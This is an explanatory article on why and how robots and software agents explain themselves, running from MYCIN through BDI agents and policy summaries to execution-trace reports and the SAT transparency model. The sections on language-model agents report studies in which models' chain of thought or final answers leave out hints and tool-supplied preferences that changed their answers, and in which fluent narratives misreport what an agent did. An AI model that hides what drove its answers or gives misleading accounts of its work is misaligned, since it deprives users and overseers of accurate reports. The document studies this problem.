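# Why autonomous agents and robots are built to explain themselves: trust, transparency, intent communication, control, education and debugging

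## What explanation facilities are and the reasons given for building them

An explanation facility is the part of a robot or software agent that reports to people what the agent did or will do, and why. An agent is a program, with or without a body, that pursues goals over time by choosing its own actions. Agents include household robots, self-driving cars, and language-model assistants that use software tools to work through a task. Engineers have built explanation facilities since the 1970s, and a 2019 review of the research sorted their reasons into seven categories: transparency, trust, collaboration, intent communication, control, education and debugging.

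Suppose a household robot tidies the kitchen while its owner is at work. She comes home, finds the milk in the bin, and asks why the robot threw it away instead of checking with her first. The explanation facility searches the robot's record of the afternoon and finds that the camera read a date on the carton, that the date had passed, and that a standing instruction covers expired food. It summarizes those entries in a sentence or two. The explanation lets the owner change the instruction or see whether the robot misread the label.

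Most research on explainable AI instead tries to explain a single output of a machine-learning model. When a neural network labels a tomato as a dog, for example, researchers want to know which features of the input led to that label. The review *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) calls this work data-driven explainable AI and distinguishes it from goal-driven explainable AI, which aims to build robots and agents that can explain their behaviour to a lay user. The distinction matters in the milk example because the robot perceived something, held a goal, picked an action and carried it out, and an explanation may have to cover any of those steps or the links between them. A robot may need both kinds of explanation, since if its camera misread the date, answering the owner's question about the milk requires explaining an image classifier's output. *Explainable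 Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats an agent's perception and its reasoning as two things to explain.

### From MYCIN to explainable agency

The first well-known explanation facility was part of MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s. MYCIN advised physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them, but took no actions itself. It was an expert system that reasoned with if-then rules its builders had acquired from medical experts, and it asked the physician questions as it reasoned. Edward Shortliffe, one of the builders, added a debugging command called RULE that displayed the rule behind the current question. According to the project's history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team then saw that the same rule, translated from program code into English, would partly justify the question to a doctor.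 Randall Davis turned RULE into a command called WHY and added another called HOW.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which a physician questions MYCIN using the commands WHY and HOW. MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help it determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established about the organism (the Gram stain, the shape, the need for oxygen) and displays the rule it is trying to apply: if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence, 0.8 on the program's scale of certainty, for a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY displays the next goal up, which is to identify the organism. HOW shows where an earlier conclusion or fact came from. When the physician asks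 how the program settled the oxygen question, it cites another rule, and when she asks about the Gram stain, it replies that she supplied that fact.

Both commands read from a record the team called a history tree. Each entry is a goal, stored under the goal that gave rise to it, along with the rules the program tried and whether they succeeded. WHY moves up the tree and HOW moves down it. The explanation therefore lists the steps the program took, which is not true of explanations from many later systems.

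By 1984 the MYCIN team had five overlapping reasons for wanting an expert system to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. The team included the last two because physicians are morally and legally responsible for acting on a program's advice and therefore have to see why it is appropriate. In the team's survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program.

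MYCIN gave advice for a human to act on. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) considered machines that act themselves. They used the term "explainable agency" for an autonomous agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. Their examples include a self-driving car that takes an unfamiliar turn and a military robot that abandons a high-priority goal for another. They mainly had in mind a debriefing, in which an agent that has carried out its instructions with little or no contact gives a summary and answers a supervisor's questions. They thought this far harder than justifying individual choices as they arise, as a film recommender might do.

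Langley and colleagues required four abilities of such an agent:

- It explains its planning, including the alternatives it considered, what it expected from each and why it preferred one.
- It reports the actions it carried out, in as much or as little detail as the listener needs, and relates them to its goals and plans.
- It explains where events departed from the plan and how it adapted.
- It puts all this in terms that people find familiar, such as beliefs, goals and activities.

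They knew of no system that had all four, and they warned that an agent with all four could still explain badly. They proposed testing the listener, for example by checking whether people who have dealt with the agent can predict what it will do in a new situation.

### Why people supply reasons when a machine gives none

That test concerns what researchers call a mental model, a person's idea of how an agent works, which she uses to predict what it will do. People form one whether or not the agent helps. The psychological case for explanation facilities starts from theory of mind, the human habit of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions, which people readily extend to machines. Anjomshoae and colleagues argue that if a robot does not explain itself, the user makes up an explanation, which may not match anything inside the machine. In the worst case, they add, the mistake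 puts the user's safety at risk.

There is good evidence that people attribute intentions to things that are not human. In a 1940s experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people described moving circles and triangles in terms of human-like actions and intentions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tendency the intentional stance and offered a justification for it. Someone playing against a good chess computer cannot work out its next move from its circuits or code, so her best hope is to treat it as a rational player that wants to win. In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) gave 90 university students pictures and one-line descriptions of eight kitchen behaviours, such as mopping the floor or burning a cake. About half the students saw a person in the pictures and the rest saw a humanoid robot.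 The two groups gave very similar ratings of how intentional the behaviour was and which kinds of explanation were plausible, but they differed systematically over goals and character traits as explanations.

People also refer to purposes when they explain the behavior of machines without faces. In the surveys for *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025), 54 people explained in this way what self-driving cars did in 14 traffic scenarios.

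Designers of explanation facilities can use findings about what explanations people expect. Tim Miller's survey of the social science, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), reports an argument by Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle that people who assign human-like traits to agents will expect explanations in the same terms they use for human behaviour. Kopecka and Such (2025) tested a similar idea in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*. They showed 180 people in the UK one of three household robots: a Toyota machine with a gripper arm, the small humanoid Nao, or Nadine, which closely resembles a woman. Each person wrote the explanation they would expect from the robot for each of ten chores. The explanations referred to mental capacities in 64% of cases for the Toyota machine, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine, so appearance made only a small difference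 (a rank correlation of 0.18).

Those percentages depend on a generous coding scheme. Kopecka and Such counted "The fridge was empty" as a reference to the robot's perception, and "To keep the plant healthy" as a reference to its desire. Someone could write either sentence without thinking the robot has a mind, and almost nobody mentioned feelings (four cases) or a choice between alternatives (two). The safer reading is that people expect to hear what the robot noticed and what it was trying to achieve, with only a minority of explanations being about sensors or programming.

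None of these studies recorded a person inventing a false reason for a robot's behaviour and then acting on it. That this happens is a plausible inference, since people who readily assign purposes will sometimes assign the wrong ones, but how often it happens and how much harm it does are separate empirical questions.

### The seven motives in the research literature

Anjomshoae and colleagues carried out the first systematic review of explainable agency. They searched IEEE Xplore, Science Direct, the ACM library and Google Scholar, collected 303 papers and kept 62. Each paper had to be relevant to explainable AI and concern goal-driven agents or robots, which could use machine learning to update what they know. It also had to date from 2008 or later, make a direct contribution (which ruled out surveys), be accessible through one of the four sources, and not duplicate a fuller version of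 the same work.

The remaining rule, which shaped the sample most, was that the explanation had to be an explicit communicative act, something done by the agent to increase another's knowledge of the agent. Text messages and patterns of coloured lights on a robot's body both qualify. The rule excludes "explicable" robots, which choose plans that match what people already expect so that nobody needs an explanation.

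The reviewers then recorded each paper's motives for providing explanations. Their table lists one paper twice under trust and another twice under collaboration, so the totals below count each paper once per motive.

| Motive | What the explanation is for | Papers naming it | Papers naming nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Showing users the system's inner workings | 28 | 9 |
| Trust | Increasing users' trust in the system | 22 | 6 |
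| Collaboration | Making a team of people and agents more efficient | 16 | 6 |
| Intent communication | Making the agent's goals and intentions understandable | 12 | 6 |
| Control | Deciding how much autonomy to grant the agent | 8 | 1 |
| Education | Letting users learn something from the system | 4 | 4 |
| Debugging | Notifying users about defects | 3 | 2 |

Of the 62 papers, 34 name one motive, 25 name two and three name three, for a total of 93 mentions. Transparency and trust are the most common motives, with 39 papers naming at least one of them and 11 naming both. Seven of the eight papers that name control also name another motive, most often transparency. The four papers that name education mostly concern agents for training people, and they name no other motive.

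Debugging and education appear in both the table and the 1984 MYCIN list. Understanding in the MYCIN list corresponds roughly to transparency in the table, and acceptance and persuasion correspond roughly to trust. The table adds collaboration, intent communication and control, which became relevant once machines began to act, because a program that only gives advice has no next action to signal and no autonomy to limit.

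*Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 32 papers on robots and virtual characters and found four motives instead of seven: trust, teamwork, ethical decision-making and robot learning. In robot learning, which is missing from the 2019 table of seven motives, explanations benefit the robot itself. A robot that shows what it has not yet learned lets its human teacher choose more informative examples.

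The table records the purposes that authors stated, but it doesn't show whether explanations achieve them. Of the papers in the review, 32% contained no evaluation, 59% reported a study with users, often in a fairly simple scenario, and 9% used a computed measure. The reviewers also graded each paper's quality, rating the motivation "good" in 40 of the 62 papers and the results "good" in 12. The field had clear reasons for building explanation facilities but little evidence about what they did. Almost half the papers date from 2017 and 2018, and none is recent enough to cover agents built on today's language models. Evaluation was still a problem in 2024, when *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots* (Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera) found no consensus on what explainability means for robots and no robust method for assessing it.

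### What people ask robots

Researchers' motives and users' questions can both guide what an explanation facility should do, but the two do not match very well. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions from 100 people. Each participant watched four or five short videos of robots doing housework, such as folding shirts or loading a dishwasher, and read two reports of chores a robot had done while its owner was out. Participants wrote down the questions they would want to ask and rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was that a robot could answer each one.

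Research on explainable AI has mostly studied "why" questions, but these made up only 9.8% of the questions collected, even though the instructions asked for questions that would require the robot to explain itself. The largest group, at 21.4%, concerned details of execution, such as what the robot did, which objects it used and how hot the pan was. The next largest groups were questions about the robot's abilities (12.6%), such as "Can you do that faster?", and requests that it assess its own performance (10.7%).

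The importance ratings follow the same pattern. People gave the highest ratings, averaging 4.01, to questions about potential problems, such as what the robot would do if it dropped something or how it makes sure that it has done a job correctly. Why-questions averaged 3.58, second from the bottom, just above questions about the robot's beliefs and feelings. Every category averaged above 3.5, so people didn't dismiss why-questions, but they considered safety and failure more important.

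Among people with little experience of robots, 23.3% of questions were about execution details, compared with 15.7% among more experienced people. The more experienced group asked more about difficult situations and how the robot makes decisions.

The low figure for "why" may understate how often people want reasons from a robot that surprises them. The videos came from public robot demonstrations and mostly showed things going well, and only a few of the written reports included a failure. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), a survey of 33 students and academics, the more a household robot's behaviour surprised people, the more likely they were to want an explanation. The 4.3% figure for questions about future actions may also be low because the participants were mostly looking at finished tasks. Wachowiak and colleagues note that each participant saw a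 given robot do a given task only once, and that people who live with a robot may come to ask different things.

Even with those reservations, the study suggests that an explanation facility that can only justify choices would leave most of these questions unanswered. The robot also has to keep a log of what it did and with which objects, and it needs some representation of what it can and cannot do.

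### Generating, communicating and receiving an explanation

An explanation can go wrong during its generation, communication or reception. Neerincx, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) distinguish these three phases in *Using Perceptual and Cognitive Explanations for Enhanced Human-Agent Team Performance*, and Anjomshoae and colleagues adopt them.

Generation means finding the reason. For the milk, this means retrieving the date, the goal and the instruction from the robot's records. The typical failure is an account unconnected to what happened. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without access to the robot's logs may confabulate a plausible reason for throwing out the milk.

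Communication covers what to pass on and in what form. The robot could describe everything it did that afternoon, give one sentence, or show a photograph of the label. Text was the most common form in the 2019 review, at 47%, followed by graphics on a screen at 21%, expressive motion and logs at 11% each, lights at 7% and speech at 3%. A true explanation can fail because it is too long or appears on a screen that nobody is looking at.

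Reception is the explanation's effect on the person. The owner may hear that the milk was out of date and wrongly conclude that the robot checks every item in the fridge, when it checks only the items it picks up. Her mental model of the robot is then less accurate than before, even though the explanation was correct. All seven motives depend on this phase because each is a motive to change what someone knows or does, and only a study of people can detect that change. Anjomshoae and colleagues add a loop from reception back to generation, since one explanation is often not enough. If the owner then asks about the yoghurt, her question gives the robot information about how she understood the first answer.

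## How an agent produces an explanation

An explanation facility can only use what the agent's design and records make available. Some agents use goals and plans written by a programmer, and the facility can extract reasons directly from them. Other agents follow a learned rule that links situations to actions and have no goals in readable form. Agents built on language models generate reasons in fluent English as they work, though those reasons may not have determined their actions.

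### Agents with written goals and plans

A BDI agent is a program written in terms of beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has adopted). Its goals and plans form a goal-plan tree, with the main goal at the top, subgoals below it and actions at the ends of the branches. Some goals require the agent to complete every branch below them, either in a set order or in any order. Other goals require it to choose one branch, and a branch may have a condition that must hold before the agent can choose it. Actions have preconditions and effects.

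*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the example of an agent that wants coffee and has three ways to get it. Coffee from the kitchen is free but poor, and the agent needs a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. Coffee from Ann's office is free and decent, but Ann has to be in. Coffee from the shop is good but costs money. One day, Ann is out, a colleague's card is available and the agent has money. The agent gets its own card and then gets coffee from the kitchen. Someone asks, "Why did you get your own card?"

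The algorithm, which Winikoff and colleagues first published in 2021, starts from that action and works up the tree, collecting three types of factor:

- Desires are the goals above the action. The algorithm skips any goal that only offers a choice, because the chosen option is more informative. "I want kitchen coffee" tells the listener more than "I want coffee".
- Beliefs are the conditions that made the action possible, along with the failed conditions that ruled out other options. The algorithm omits preconditions that the agent's own earlier steps brought about. An agent that walked to the shop and bought coffee doesn't need to add that it was at the shop.
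- Preferences, which Winikoff calls valuings, come from the options the agent passed over. If an option was available and the agent chose another, the algorithm records that it preferred the one it chose.

For the question about the card, this procedure yields six factors.

| Factor | Source in the tree | Kept if the question is "instead of a colleague's card?" |
|---|---|---|
| Desire: get coffee from the kitchen | Goal above the action | No |
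| Belief: I have my own card | Condition for getting its own card | Yes |
| Belief: a staff card is available | Condition for choosing the kitchen | No |
| Belief: Ann is not in her office | Failed condition for choosing her office | No |
| Preference: my own card over a colleague's | Available option not taken | Yes |
| Preference: kitchen coffee over shop coffee | Available option not taken | No |

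Six factors are too many for a simple question about a card, and the person asking probably had one alternative in mind. A contrastive question, "Why did you do X instead of F?", names that alternative, F, which is called the foil. Winikoff's 2026 paper extends the algorithm to answer such questions. The extended algorithm finds the lowest point in the tree where the paths to X and F meet, and drops the reasons that apply equally to both. The agent's own card and a colleague's card both serve the goal of getting a staff card, so the facts about the kitchen, Ann and the shop don't explain the choice between them. The remaining reasons are that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

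How much the filter removes depends on where the two paths diverge. If someone asks why the agent got its card instead of going to the shop, the choice is at the top of the tree, so the filter keeps all six factors. The algorithm also drops the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that a person who asks about one action found the earlier ones unsurprising. When the person names no foil, the algorithm identifies the actions the agent could have started instead and keeps every factor that is relevant to at least one of them.

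To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes and at most five levels, to resemble a published tree for a robot that makes pancakes. For the actions in each tree, he compared the number of factors in the full explanation with the number in the contrastive explanation for each valid foil. As full explanations grew past 10 factors, the median contrastive explanation stayed about the same length. Two trees from a programming competition, for an elevator controller and a logistics system, also gave much shorter contrastive explanations. Because this test involved no listeners, Winikoff ran a separate experiment on how people respond.

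A contrastive explanation can leave out what the listener wanted to know if the software uses the wrong foil, the alternative that the action is compared with. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The software uses tossing the pancake as the foil, so it explains the action with "because I have a spatula". It filters out the fact that the first side was ready, which is what someone would need to know if they wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment.

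BDI explanations draw on the same tree and conditions that the agent used to choose its actions, much as MYCIN's answers drew on its history tree. The preferences in these explanations are less reliable than the rest, because the algorithm infers them from the agent's choice. It can report that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee, but not that the price was the reason. Winikoff notes that a programmer can add each option's effects on the agent's values to the tree, which allows a more precise answer.

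### Agents that follow a policy

Many robots follow a policy instead of a goal-plan tree. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) gives the example of a robot vacuum, whose policy may include reversing when it encounters stairs. A programmer can write a policy by hand, or a robot can acquire one through reinforcement learning, by trying actions and coming to favour those that earn more reward. A learned policy may be a large table or a neural network, and a person who reads either will learn little about what the robot will do.

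Software can turn a policy into sentences of the form "I do X when Y" if it has words for the conditions that matter. Suppose a vacuum's policy depends on two conditions:

| Stairs ahead? | Battery low? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Reverse |
| Yes | No | Reverse |
| No | Yes | Return to the dock |
| No | No | Vacuum |

To answer "When do you reverse?", the software collects the states in which the robot reverses and looks for the shortest description that covers them and no others. The robot reverses at stairs whatever its battery level, so the description leaves out the battery and becomes "I reverse when there are stairs ahead." The description for returning to the dock needs both conditions: "I return to the dock when my battery is low and there are no stairs ahead." For questions such as "What do you do when your battery is low?", the software starts from the condition and looks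 up the action.

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that automatically describes a robot's policy and answers both general and targeted questions from the people who work with it. They applied it to robots controlled by hand-written conditional rules, learned tables, or neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. They pointed out that even coworkers who can inspect a robot's code may gain no useful insight from it, especially when statistical methods produced the policy.

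The summary's accuracy depends on the software's vocabulary. If the vacuum's sensor registers dark carpet as a drop, the robot will reverse there too. Software with no term for dark carpet cannot describe this correctly, and may report that the robot reverses only at stairs. A realistic policy also covers far more than four states, so designers have to decide which ones to show a person who is judging how much autonomy to allow.

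Even an accurate summary of an agent's behavior leaves out the purpose of the action. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, describe a user who asks a robot for a cold fizzy drink but sees it go to the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The user may want to know what led to this, and a good answer would be "Your younger brother drank it this morning." They may also want to know what the robot is trying to achieve, such as saving the cold drink for when the user goes out later. The summary "I go to the pantry when someone asks for a drink and the refrigerator has none" partly explains what led to the action but doesn't explain its goal. Sakai and Nagai argue that an agent with a learned policy can ultimately explain only that an action should maximize its total reward.

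Researchers have tried to extract more information about such agents' decisions. One approach Sakai and Nagai describe divides the expected reward for an action by source. This could show whether the vacuum reversed more to avoid a fall or to clean more floor. Sakai and Nagai favour agents that learn an explicit model of how the world responds to their actions, because these agents can refer to the results they expected.

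People can also ask contrastive questions about policies. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, generated answers to such questions for robots whose actions have uncertain results. In an online study with 100 people, they found that these answers could help people understand the robot's policy better and with less mental effort.

### Language-model agents and execution traces

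A language-model agent takes a request in ordinary language, then alternates between generating text and using tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code. An explanation of what it did can draw on the model's own statements about its reasons. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a user can also ask the model afterwards why it did something. An explanation can also draw on the execution trace, which records what the agent observed, which tools it called and what they returned. If a search returned nothing, the trace contains the empty result even if the model later describes the search differently.

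Two papers give reasons to doubt a model's own explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model generates an explanation of its answer through the same process as the answer, without access to information about that process. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that an agent's stated plans and reasons for using a tool may be plausible after-the-fact justifications that played no causal role in the outcome.

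The trace is more dependable as a record of events, but it can be far too long for a user to read. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, developed a method that turns it into a structured report and then into a short narrative. Suppose a user asks an agent which of two bands formed first. The method would proceed as follows:

1. It converts the trace into a standard sequence of steps and splits the request into requirements. Here the agent has to establish when each band formed and which date is earlier.
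2. At each step, a language model judges whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled. It also looks for evidence on that requirement, either in the agent's own notes and tool inputs or in what the tools returned. It has to cite the trace entries that support each judgment.
3. Conventional code checks the citations, discards any judgment without valid support, and compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence by fixed rules.
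4. A language model writes the narrative from the finished report, under instructions to add nothing to it.

The comparison in the third step labels each requirement. If the agent looks up only the first band and then answers, the second band's date is labelled "ungrounded", because the agent treated it as settled without any evidence in the trace. If a search returned the date but the agent carried on as though it were unknown, the label is "missed external evidence". The labels show the user where the agent's behaviour departed from what it had found, which the agent's own account might omit.

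Vineis and colleagues applied the method to 548 traces from agents that answer questions with tools. Human annotators produced reference reports for 32 of the traces from the original records. The method correctly reproduced an average of 81.6% of the reference entries, compared with 6.1% when the same language model filled in the whole report from a single prompt. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counted an entry as wrong if any detail was wrong, and from the complicated form, which suits a step-by-step method. The method scored lower on one of the three agents, at 64.4%.

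When the language model wrote a narrative directly from the trace, human raters agreed in 73% of cases that it contained the essential information, but they rejected 46% of these narratives outright as unfaithful to the trace. A second language model, used as a judge, rated overall quality positively for 83% of the 23 direct narratives that both it and humans rated, while humans did so for only 22%. A fluent narrative can evidently seem complete while misreporting what the agent did, and an automated check may miss the problem.

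An explanation based on a trace can accurately describe the agent's recorded behaviour without revealing what happened inside the model. For example, the label "ungrounded" means that the trace contains no evidence for the second band's date, but the date could have come from the model's training or been a guess.

### Reports and rationalizations

A faithful explanation reports what caused the action, while an unfaithful one may only sound plausible. The answer about the staff card is largely faithful because it lists conditions the program checked. An engineer can also aim for explanations that a person would find natural. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2018) called their version of this *Rationalization* and used neural machine translation to produce explanations in ordinary language.

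A rationalization can be correct, and it may be easier to follow than a list of conditions. However, a system that learns to produce natural-sounding reasons will not necessarily produce true ones, and a user cannot tell from the text whether a reason is true. That may not matter much for some purposes, such as keeping a user comfortable around a game character, but it matters a great deal if the user wants to know which instruction to change.

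A language model's chain of thought doesn't fit neatly into either category. The model writes it before the answer, so the text can influence the answer, unlike a justification written afterward. But the text can also omit something that influenced the answer just as much. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how often such omissions occur.

### How often stated reasoning omits what drove the answer

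In the most common test, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, record its answer, and then ask again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, they infer that the hint influenced it and check whether the chain of thought mentions that influence.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. One type attributed the suggested answer to a Stanford professor, and another claimed to come from unauthorized access to the answer key. The hints changed the answer to the suggested option in 10,276 cases. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases and left out this apparent cause of the change in the rest. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

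How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor's opinion in 53.9%, and the hint that the model itself had given a certain answer in an earlier conversation in 35.5%. This pattern is a problem for an explanation facility, because a user could easily overlook deference to an authority or to an earlier answer.

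Users often see only the final answer, which omits much more than the chain of thought does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used a keyword search to find references to the hint in 10,506 cases where the hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not, and in another 11.8% neither did. A user who read only the answer would therefore have found no mention of the hint in about two thirds of cases. A keyword search can detect that a text mentions the hint, but not that it admits to relying on it.

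Multiple-choice questions differ greatly from the work of an agent, which gets much of its information through tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, tested models under conditions closer to that work. They gave 15 open-weight models clues to a user's preferences, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative, and then asked for a response to a scenario such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The clue appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, and it was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

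Gema and colleagues used a stricter standard than a mention of the clue. They checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. From this they calculated how often a model follows a preference silently:

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half of a model's answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, then 20% of all answers follow the preference with no record of the decision in the reasoning.

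On all 15 models, the reasoning recorded the decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when it came from the user. It also did so less often for raw material than for a summary. Silent adoption was between 3 and 21 percentage points higher for clues from tools. The pattern held for the five largest models. The researchers wrote the tool call into the conversation themselves, whereas a working agent would choose to look up the information.

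Asking for better explanations did not reliably help. Gema and colleagues instructed the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and state how it shaped the answer. The gap in silent adoption between clues from tools and clues in user messages then shrank on seven models and grew on four. On four of the seven, it shrank mainly because the models silently adopted clues in the user's message more often.

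All of these percentages depend on how researchers define and detect an acknowledgment. A second classifier applied to Young's cases gave a rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. Young reported 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Yanda Chen and colleagues had reported 39% for the same model in 2025 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment explain the difference. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), a study of language-model agents, found that the measured mismatch between stated and actual decisions varied about tenfold, depending on whether the agent marked its decision with an explicit tag or a simple program had to guess the decision from the text.

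Researchers also disagree about what an omission means. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because an incomplete explanation is not necessarily false and every step the model wrote down may have contributed to its answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may act as a slight bias that builds up over many steps, mostly without appearing in the text. These arguments are a good reason not to call every omission a fabrication, but someone who relies on the explanation to learn why the answer changed still needs to know about the hint.

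### Testing an explanation by changing the input

Planted hints cover only influences that researchers thought of in advance. Another test is whether an explanation correctly predicts what the model will do when part of the prompt changes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that looks for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt.

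In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by the first parameter, rounds down and adds the second, so with the inputs 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma stated that it returns 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic alone, the error appeared in 1 of 30. The names had misled the model, and the experiment is much stronger evidence of this than the model's own account of its error would be.

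Such an investigation costs about $1 to $2 per behaviour and requires rerunning the model. Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether one could find the cause inside the network without the experiments. They gave an AI agent three tools that read a model's internal activity and asked it to predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved on predictions from the transcript alone. The tools usually picked up both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other.

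A plausible but unfaithful explanation can raise a user's trust, but it misleads someone looking for a fault. Suppose Gemma had explained its error by saying it forgot whether the upper limit was included. Many programmers would find this convincing because they make the same mistake. They might then add a comment about the upper limit and leave the parameter names unchanged.

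## Transparency: showing an agent's state, reasons and plans

Transparency is the extent to which a person can see an agent's state, reasons, plans and limits. Designers pursue it mainly to help a supervisor decide in time whether to step in. Someone supervising several drones has to judge their plan while they are in the air, whereas a programmer investigating why Gemma got a range of numbers wrong can spend all afternoon on it.

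A supervisor of autonomous machines needs what psychologists call situation awareness of those machines. In Mica Endsley's 1995 theory, situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) illustrates them with a military pilot who sees three enemy aircraft flying close together, works out what they are there to do, and judges how likely they are to attack.

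### The three-level model

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, turned Endsley's theory into a guide to what an interface should display. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model also borrows from the BDI framework, so it covers an agent's goals and intentions as well as its surroundings. One of their examples is IMPACT, a US military project to build a control screen for one operator managing several uncrewed vehicles of different types. The operator calls a "play", a ready-made manoeuvre, often with a short spoken command. The software then works out a plan, and the operator decides whether to use it.

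Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goal and the actions it proposes. At this level, the IMPACT screen shows the goal of the play, the basic routes, and each vehicle's role, fuel, speed and altitude. Chen and colleagues suggest displaying such figures against their limits, for example by showing the remaining fuel relative to a full tank.

Level 2 adds the agent's reasons, including the constraints it worked under. An operator may wonder why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle. If the screen draws vehicles larger when they suit the plan better, she can see at a glance that the nearest one is a poor match. A grid of blocks can show the total fuel supply, with the amount a new plan would use highlighted. Highlighted blocks below the refuelling line turn red.

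Level 3 covers the agent's predictions and their uncertainty. A timeline shows how long each vehicle will need, and wide margins around a projected path mean the vehicle may not follow it exactly. A colour-coded list shows the reliability of each of the agent's inputs, so the operator may notice that the plan depends on an old weather report. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges and graphics over bare probabilities, which people tend to misread. For example, a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the odds increase from 19:1 to 99:1.

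An interface can usefully offer some SAT levels without the others, unlike the levels in Endsley's theory, each of which builds on the one below. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result. A later paper, *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, extends the model to two-way transparency for agents that work as teammates instead of tools.

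The 2014 report contains no experiment, but Chen and colleagues predicted that transparency would not always raise trust, because a display that shows an agent is unreliable should lower it. They also expected the operator's workload to rise with the amount of information on the screen, unless the software did some of the calculation.

### Untrained observers and a robot's live decisions

Unlike drone operators, passers-by who meet a robot receive no training. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested whether such people understand a robot better if they can watch its decision process. Their robot, R5, is a cheap tracked machine that searches a space for humans. Its program has six "drives", each with a priority and a condition that triggers it. The robot roams by default, and it backs away and turns when it senses a nearby obstacle. When it detects heat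 that could come from a person, it moves about and flashes coloured lights so that the person will walk around in front of it, which helps its heat sensor confirm that someone is there. Software called ABOD3 draws the drives as a diagram and highlights each one as it becomes active. The researchers did not explain the diagram to the observers.

In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video online; 22 saw only the robot and 23 also saw the diagram. In the second, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself for at least three minutes. A large monitor beside the pen showed the live diagram to 27 of them and was off for the other 28. Everyone then answered open-ended questions, such as what the robot's task was, why its lights flashed and what the person with it was doing. A researcher scored each answer from 0 (wrong or missing) to 2 (accurate),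 for a total between 0 and 6.

| Measure | Experiment | Robot only | Robot and diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of understanding (0–6) | Video | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Accuracy of understanding (0–6) | Live | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | Video | 68% | 74% |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | Live | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | Video | 36% | 65% |
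| Said the robot was thinking | Live | 46% | 56% |

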